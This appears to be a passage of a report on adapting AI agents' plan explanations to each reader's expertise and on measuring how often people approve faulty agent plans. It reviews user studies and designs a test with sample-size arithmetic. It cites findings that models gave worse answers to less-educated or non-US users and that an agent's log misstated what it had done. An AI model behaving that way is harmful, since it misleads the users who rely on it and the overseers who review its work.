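Which facts must always appear can also depend on the reader's situation. Doctors don't generally recommend prescription drugs to help smokers under 18 quit, so a correct answer for a teenager differs from one for an adult. In the migration example, a customer with read-only access already can't save, so it would be wrong to warn her that she will lose that ability.

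### What readers like and what they understand

How much readers like a tailored explanation may not match how much it helps them. *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) analysed 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from June 2024. GPT-4 Turbo rated the expertise of the user and of the replies, and a language-model method estimated the user's satisfaction. Satisfaction was lower when replies were below the user's level, mainly on complex tasks. An administrator who gets the beginner's version will probably be annoyed. Novices also seemed more satisfied with expert-level replies, but the study was correlational and didn't test whether they understood them.

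In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), thirteen employees answered exam questions about a software product with help from an assistant. Each person had two ten-minute sessions, and in one of them the assistant tailored its answers to their job role. Novices got more explanation and step-by-step directions, and experts got shorter answers with more jargon. On questions where people used the assistant, the average score was 62.0% with tailoring and 58.1% without. For people with intermediate expertise, however, the average was lower with tailoring (51.3%) than without (56.3%). Participants rated the tailored answers as more helpful but harder to understand.

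Four of the novices later compared pairs of answers without a time limit and found the tailored one easier to understand 86% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that the longer answers had been a burden during the exam. The scores are weak evidence because there were only four or five people at each level of expertise, but time pressure is a plausible reason to shorten an explanation for any reader. If the migration is about to start, the manager's explanation should mention the 20-minute pause in the first sentence.

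Simplifying text can improve understanding if it keeps the content. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) found that "minimally lossy" simplification, which aims to preserve as much information as possible, significantly improved comprehension of expert text. However, *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (2025) cites an experiment in which simpler explanations sped up decisions but made people more likely to rely too much on the AI system.

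The best type of explanation also varies with what the reader knows. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who could solve a problem themselves did very well with a summary of the model's reasoning. For people with only some familiarity, the summary was the most harmful type of explanation, and arguments for and against the answer worked best. A developer who knows a little about migrations may therefore need more than a shorter version of the administrator's explanation.

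### Guessing expertise from the conversation

A system can ask users about their expertise or infer it from what they write. *Clarify User Expertise* (Cao and Huang, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could infer expertise from a single question. GPT-4o saw each question five times and each time chose one of five levels or "unknown". With a plain prompt, agreement between runs (kappa) was 0.41 on one set of questions and 0.31 on another. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the lower figure to 0.70, but mainly because GPT-4o then answered "unknown" about 90% of the time. The questions came from standard tests, not from real users whose expertise could be compared with the guesses, so "unknown" may well have been the best answer.

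Technical wording is a poor clue to a user's expertise because anyone can paste it. In the exam study, novices often copied the questions almost word for word, despite instructions not to. Their messages contained more product jargon than the experts' (1.97 terms on average, against 1.22), and a language model rated them as more expert. A system that relied on these clues would have given novices the short, technical answers. Similarly, a manager who pastes an error message from a log may look like an engineer.

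A model may not simplify its explanation even when a user directly signals confusion. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) compared a model's text before and after users signalled that they hadn't understood, using an index that estimates how much schooling a reader needs. The index fell by 15% for explanations of sleep and 14% for black holes, but rose by 38% for the board game Quarto. These are averages from only 14 dialogues, and the results varied widely.

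Assumptions about a group can also make answers worse. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) found that models of the time gave less accurate and less truthful answers to users with less education, weaker English or origins outside the US. Job titles are a safer guide to expertise than nationality, but still a crude one, since a support manager may have spent ten years running databases.

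Cao and Huang propose asking the user short questions first. Their system asked 1.2 questions on average and was nearly three times as accurate at estimating expertise, though it was trained on simulated users to choose its questions. When explaining its plan, an agent can avoid judging the user's expertise by asking what she needs, with a question such as "Do you want the technical steps, or only what will change for customers?"

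Once the system has identified a user as a beginner, it may have to add facts. *ExPerT* (2026), which infers expertise from a user's wording and typing behaviour, starts its explanation of molecular symmetry for novices by defining "molecule" and "symmetry". Such background belongs on the fact list too, because a wrong definition can mislead a beginner as badly as a wrong step.

### A robot that remembers what it has explained

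A system can also adjust the detail to what it has already told each person. Gebellí, Hriscu and colleagues describe such an architecture in *Personalised Explainable Robots Using LLMs*. Their robot patrols a hospital's geriatric unit and alerts nurses to problems, such as a patient who has fallen.

When a nurse asks a question, one language model summarises the robot's logs from the last five minutes and another identifies the topic. The system then retrieves the rules developers have written about the robot's behaviour in that situation. Another model summarises what the nurse probably knows, based on her earlier questions and her use of the app, and notes any gap of two weeks or more. The last model combines all this into an answer.

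The evidence consists of qualitative examples with three simulated users, based on two months of real logs. A user new to the system received a detailed answer, an active user received a short one, and a user back from a long holiday received a detailed answer that referred to earlier conversations. Nobody measured whether nurses understood these answers or whether the short one left out anything important.

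A follow-up, Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, stores each point that the robot has explained and estimates the probability that the user still remembers it after time t as

P = e^(−λt),

where λ sets how fast people forget. If λ is 0.05 per day, the probability is 70% after a week and 22% after 30 days.

The most selective design wrote a full explanation, then searched its stored memory of the user for related points. A second model shortened the explanation only if the search found any. A week after the first conversation, explanations were 39% shorter on topics the user had heard about and 2.5% shorter on new ones. When the same design used the whole memory instead of searching it, explanations of new topics were 38% shorter, so the system was cutting detail the user had never heard.

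These tests used synthetic conversations and measured how long the explanations were, not whether they left out facts. The researchers read a tenth of the explanations and found them truthful. But the memory records what the robot explained, which may differ from what the user learned. For example, a manager might not have read a message they received about last month's pause, so an agent should repeat facts that everyone must see, even if it stated them recently.

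### Letting users set the detail

Users can also choose the level of detail themselves. Panigrahi and August gave 16 people, mostly academics, a chat interface with a slider for the complexity of each answer. Thirteen liked the flexibility, but ten wanted the levels to be more distinct. The slider adjusted scientific answers. With an agent's plan, a lower setting could also hide something the user needs to approve.

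In research on agent interfaces, *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found that users differ in how much communication they want, and recommends emphasising milestones and collapsing routine actions. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested an interface for inspecting what an agent has done. Eight participants took an average of 90 seconds to answer a question about a run with the new interface, compared with 145 seconds with an existing dashboard. The test compared two interfaces, not different levels of detail, so it doesn't show whether a detail setting would help people understand a plan.

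For the migration, a slider should affect only the optional facts. Each level should add facts to the level below without removing any. A program can enforce this if it selects the facts before the model writes. The step that drops the index must stay visible even when the interface collapses the other steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and calls for explicit confirmation of irreversible actions.

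### When users compare their explanations

Separate explanations can leave colleagues with incompatible beliefs. For example, the manager might read that "the site will stay online" while the developer reads that "saves will fail for 20 minutes". Both statements may be true, since customers can still view their data, but the manager might promise customers an uninterrupted upgrade.

If every version contains only claims that follow from one consistent list, the versions can't contradict each other. They can still give conflicting impressions by leaving things out, which is another reason to show everyone the interruption. Costs should also come from the full task model, because a simpler model can understate them.

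The list can change after people have read their versions. If a second trial takes 40 minutes, the system has to correct all three explanations, so it needs a record of which facts it gave each reader. Gebellí and colleagues suggest, as future work, that a robot explaining something to Alice while Bob is listening should also update its estimate of what Bob knows. In a meeting with all three readers, the agent can combine the facts selected for each of them and use wording the manager will understand.

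## Testing whether users catch plan errors

A support manager can read an explanation written at her level and still approve a plan that loses data. To find out how often this happens, a tester has to show users a mix of sound plans and plans with known errors, and record which ones they accept. Asking users whether the explanation was clear doesn't measure how often they approve faulty plans.

### What to count

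Suppose 20 engineers each review two migration plans, one sound and one whose backup misses recent data. Sixteen accept the sound plan and ten accept the faulty one. The tester can calculate:

- **Recall**, the share of sound plans that users accept: 16/20 = 80%.
- **Wrong acceptance**, the share of faulty plans that users accept: 10/20 = 50%.
- **False trust**, the share of accepted plans that are faulty: 10/26 ≈ 38%.

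False trust depends on how many faulty plans the test includes. If w is the share of plans that are faulty, r is recall and b is wrong acceptance, then

false trust = wb / (wb + (1 − w)r).

If only one plan in ten were faulty, the same engineers would have a false trust of 6.5%, even though they would be no better at spotting errors. A tester therefore can't compare false trust between studies unless the studies had the same share of faulty plans.

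Studies also have to report recall and wrong acceptance together, because a user can get a wrong acceptance of 0% by rejecting every plan or a recall of 100% by accepting every plan. An explanation helps people tell good plans from bad ones only if it widens the gap between the two rates. If it raises both by the same amount, it has only made people more willing to accept plans.

### Five ways to present an answer

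Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati used these measures in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high school graduates and gave them problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough physics, chemistry and mathematics to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each participant judged whether DeepSeek R1's answers to eight problems were correct, and four of the eight were wrong. Each wrong judgment reduced a $2 bonus by 25 cents.

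The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. A second model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments. For the supporting argument, the researchers told it to explain why the answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

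| Shown with the answer | Recall | Wrong acceptance | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Supporting argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

(The last column uses the paper's appendix, because some accuracy figures in the main text don't match the acceptance rates.)

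False trust can be a misleading measure on its own. People who read the supporting argument accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer, but their false trust was lower because they also accepted many more right answers.

These figures contradict some of the paper's claims. The paper says that reasoning traces and supporting arguments significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but false trust, as the paper defines it, was highest with the answer alone. The paper also says that only people shown arguments for and against accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group. People shown the summary or the full trace also did both, though the full trace reduced acceptance of wrong answers by only 0.2 points.

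Users judged almost the same share of plans correctly with the full trace as with the arguments for and against, so the choice between them depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Compared with the trace, the two-sided arguments lowered the share of faulty plans accepted by 7.1 points and the share of sound plans accepted (recall) by 7.3. If one plan in ten is faulty, sound plans are nine times as common, so the two-sided arguments are better only if accepting a faulty plan does more than about nine times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. That is probably true of a migration that could lose customer data.

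### How strong the evidence is

The differences are small for a study of this size. The researchers compared two-sided arguments, for and against, with each of the other conditions, using a statistical model meant to allow for differences between participants and problems. Two of their 12 comparisons of people's judgments were significant at the usual 5% level. People made more correct judgments with two-sided arguments than with the answer alone (p = 0.032). The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a supporting argument as with two-sided arguments (p = 0.017). Neither result would be significant after a standard correction for making 12 comparisons, which lowers the threshold to about 0.004.

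The uncertainty is probably also larger than the paper reports. The second result rests on 100 judgments in one group and 96 in the other. The standard error of a log odds ratio estimated from that many yes-or-no judgments can't be below

2√(1/100 + 1/96) ≈ 0.29,

but the published interval implies 0.23. A simpler comparison of the two rates in the same appendix has an interval that includes zero. The drop in wrong acceptance from 54.2% with the answer alone to 46.9% with two-sided arguments wasn't significant even in the main analysis (p = 0.156).

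It is also unclear why the two-sided arguments would help. They could be up to 500 words, twice the limit for the supporting argument. No group saw only the arguments against, so criticism alone might have worked just as well. In the paper's example, where the answer is right, the case against it mostly lists mistakes that someone might have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half. Participants may have noticed that such objections were weak.

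The problems were exam questions, which differ from plans in ways that could matter. A plan has separate steps, and a user may know things about her own database that the agent doesn't. For the migration, an argument against the plan could be "The backup runs before writes stop, so it may miss data." The user can check the order of the steps and judge the risk herself. But an objection that a language model makes up can turn her against a sound plan, so the agent should base objections on the same evidence as its other claims. One source of objections is a list of what the verifier didn't check.

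### When people approve an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), the largest of the studies that used actual plans, found that participants had almost no ability to tell good plans from bad ones. The 248 participants used an assistant built on GPT-3.5 for six simulated tasks: currency trades, a credit card payment, a TV repair, alarms, flights and a trip to Japan. The assistant wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both and some could do neither.

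Three of the plans were sound and three had faults. The currency plan, for example, put two trades into one main step, so the assistant would make only the first. Before each plan ran, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome.

The paper combines trust in good plans and distrust of bad ones into a single score, which was about 50% in all four groups. The plans stayed the same for the 127 people who couldn't edit them, so the two rates can be separated for these people. They trusted the plans about 87% of the time, whether the plans were sound or faulty.

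The labels "sound" and "faulty" behind that result don't always match how the plans performed. The researchers rated the credit card plan as faulty because it lacked a step to look up the full card number, yet 78% of fully automatic runs succeeded. The Japan plan was rated sound, but only 6% of automatic runs succeeded, because the assistant usually picked the wrong itinerary. Participants who trusted the credit card plan were therefore right more often than their scores suggest. In a new test, the tester should run each plan first to confirm that the planted fault changes the outcome.

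Letting people edit plans didn't make up for their failure to spot faults. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. The tutorial had explained that each main step becomes one action, and the interface had a button for splitting steps, but the success rate on the currency task rose only from 0% to between 10% and 13%. People also made sound plans worse. The alarm plan started with the top quality rating of 5, and after editing it averaged 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other. Success on that task was 95% and 89% in the groups that couldn't edit, and 75% and 82% in the groups that could.

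Approving actions one at a time helped more when the fault appeared during the run. For the Japan trip, it raised success from 3–6% to 22–23%, but most participants still let the wrong itinerary through.

The assistant failed about a third of the tasks even when it had a top-rated plan, but that result is now dated. How people review plans may have changed less, although newer agents probably make fewer and subtler mistakes, which would give users less practice at finding them. The study also can't separate the effects of faulty plans and risk, because the three tasks with faulty plans were also the three that people considered riskiest.

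### When people review what an agent did

After a run, a user can compare the agent's answer with a record of its actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of this with 12 people each. They used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks such as ordering a pizza or working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Of 31 attempts that finished without running out of time or hitting technical problems, 16 ended in a wrong result. One participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart had only two. Participants also found the log long and repetitive.

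The second study compared three shorter displays of finished runs, and participants judged whether the agent's answer was right. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a display based on the requirements of the task. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by citing the "reasonable" process behind it, but they also felt lost when a display showed too little of the process.

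The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It reduced the time people took to find errors by 0.65 standard deviations. Accuracy improved by only 0.18, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful effect. When people missed an error, their confidence in the agent's answer was 0.85 higher than before. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a real gain in accuracy, but it provides little evidence that a clearer record alone helps people catch more errors.

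In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a check fail, and sometimes had a defect that passed every check. People readily identified the faulty code when a check failed. They often missed the defects that passed every check, but were still highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't reveal the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

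Developers' habits outside the laboratory make silent defects especially likely to be missed. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers plan with agents, monitor them and review their work afterwards, but that some treat passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews. It also cites a comparison of oversight strategies for computer-use agents, in which the strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

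Many organisations depend on this kind of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. If reviewers accept most of the faulty work they see, the number of reviews a system receives is little evidence of its safety.

### Why ratings are no substitute

In the exam study, participants rated the supporting argument as helpful for 83.0% of answers, compared with 72.4% for two-sided arguments, 64.0% for summaries and 56.5% for full traces. They also accepted wrong answers most often when shown the supporting argument, so a builder who relied on helpfulness ratings would have chosen the explanation that protected users least from errors.

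Ratings within a single condition can mislead too. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Palod and colleagues interpret this as a sign that convincing traces make people worse at detecting errors. But participants judged the answer before rating the trace, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

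How much users say they trust a plan can depend more on the user than on the plan. In the daily assistant study, people with more experience of language models reported more trust in the assistant on all four scales, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.41. But experience had almost no correlation (0.05) with how well their trust matched the quality of the plans. Participants who could edit plans were less confident in them, but no better at telling which ones to trust.

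The time users spend on a plan and how much they interact with the agent are also poor substitutes for testing whether they catch errors. Someone who spends ten minutes on a plan may have been studying every step or watching a video. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, people described long exchanges with an agent in which they replied only "yes", "no" or "fix this".

### Why people miss errors

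People may accept faulty plans because the text is fluent, because checking takes effort, or because they have no good way to check. The studies provide some evidence for all three explanations, and the strongest evidence is for the last.

Fluency probably matters, since an argument written to support a wrong answer raised acceptance of it. However, long, clumsy raw reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers just as much as the polished argument did. The assistant's plans in the 2025 study were plain numbered lists. People may trust text because it looks like an orderly procedure, even if they wouldn't call it persuasive.

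The effort of checking matters too. People interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues checked less when they were in a hurry or when the agent had often been right before. But effort doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues helped people find errors faster without clearly making them more accurate. The problem also persisted in the exam study, where people lost part of their bonus for each mistake.

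Having a way to check the answer makes a larger difference. Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they knew the solution judged correctly 80.0% of the time, compared with 46.7% of those who couldn't solve the problem. These groups may differ in other ways, but the coding study also suggests that checking helps, because people readily caught the defects that a failed check revealed. Participants needed evidence that would look different if the code were wrong. Access to tools wasn't enough, since those who missed silent defects could have run a more revealing test.

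For the migration, "The backup succeeded" is weak evidence because it would also be true of a stale backup. "The backup finished at 14:02 and writes stopped at 14:05" lets an engineer see that three minutes of data may be missing. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues that fits this advice. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or when the explanation contained inconsistencies.

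None of these studies tested whether people catch more errors when a verifier supplies the claims in an explanation, so a builder who wants to know has to test it.

### A small test for plan explanations

Suppose a builder wants to compare the agent's own explanation of a plan with a grounded one. The grounded version reports what the verifier checked and what it left out. The builder prepares eight tasks similar to the migration and writes a sound and a faulty plan for each. For the migration, the faulty plan might have any of these errors:

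| Fault | Why the verifier misses it | Sound version |
|---|---|---|
| Backs up before stopping writes | No fact for the backup's age | Stops writes first |
| Stores the backup on a disk that the migration wipes | The goal doesn't require a backup at the end | Uses remote storage |
| Drops an index that the nightly report needs | No fact for the report | Rebuilds the index |
| Migrates last month's copy of the database | No fact for which copy is live | Migrates the live database |

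Users would rarely see the faults that a verifier reports, so the test uses faults that the verifier misses. Using them also tests the main danger of a grounded explanation, which is that reading "the plan passed all checks" might make people more willing to accept an error that no check covers.

Each participant reviews four sound plans and four faulty ones, each for a different task. Another participant sees the opposite version of each plan, so that a difficult task affects the results for both sound and faulty plans. A random half of the participants get the agent's explanation, and the other half get the grounded one. The system must write both kinds of explanation as it would in use, without knowing which plans are faulty.

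Participants decide whether to run each plan, with the documents, tools and time they would have at work. If they reject a plan, they also identify the problem. A person who rejects the stale-backup plan because she thinks migration costs too much hasn't caught the error, so the builder should count such rejections separately. The main result is how often participants accept a flawed plan. The builder should also decide in advance how large a drop in recall would be unacceptable.

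To detect a fall in wrong acceptance from p₁ = 50% to p₂ = 40%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, each group needs

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² = 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 385

judgments of faulty plans. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the two chosen error rates.

Four judgments from one person give less information than one judgment from each of four people, because some people are more suspicious than others. To correct for this, the builder multiplies the required number of judgments by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of faulty plans each person judges and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgments. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.3, so each group needs 501 judgments, which takes 126 people per group and 252 in all. If ρ is 0.3, each group needs 183 people. A pilot can give a rough estimate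 of ρ.

By the same formula, the exam study, with about 100 judgments of wrong answers per condition, could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. The largest difference it found between conditions in the rate of accepting wrong answers was 11.1 points.

Paying 252 people at most $5 each, as in that study, would cost up to $1,260 before platform fees. This budget is realistic for testing plans that ordinary users approve, but database engineers are harder to find and cost much more. Showing each person both kinds of explanation, on different plans, would reduce the number of participants to about 174 when ρ is 0.1. However, someone who has just read a list of unchecked risks may look for similar risks in the next plan.

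A team with only 12 engineers can't measure a 10-point change, but it can find serious problems. If all 12 accept the plan with the stale backup, the true acceptance rate among similar engineers is probably at least 78% (one-sided 95% bound). That is reason enough to change the explanation before running a larger test.

People in a test where half the plans are faulty may be more alert than they would be at work. The formula for false trust can adjust for a lower share of faulty plans, but not for the loss of attention that comes with repeated success. To measure this loss directly, the builder could give each person ten plans, only one of them faulty. Each person would then judge only one faulty plan, so the test would need 385 people per group. Alternatively, the agent could occasionally show its regular users a faulty plan during normal work. The team would have to tell users about this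 beforehand, and a program would have to block the faulty plan from running if someone approved it.
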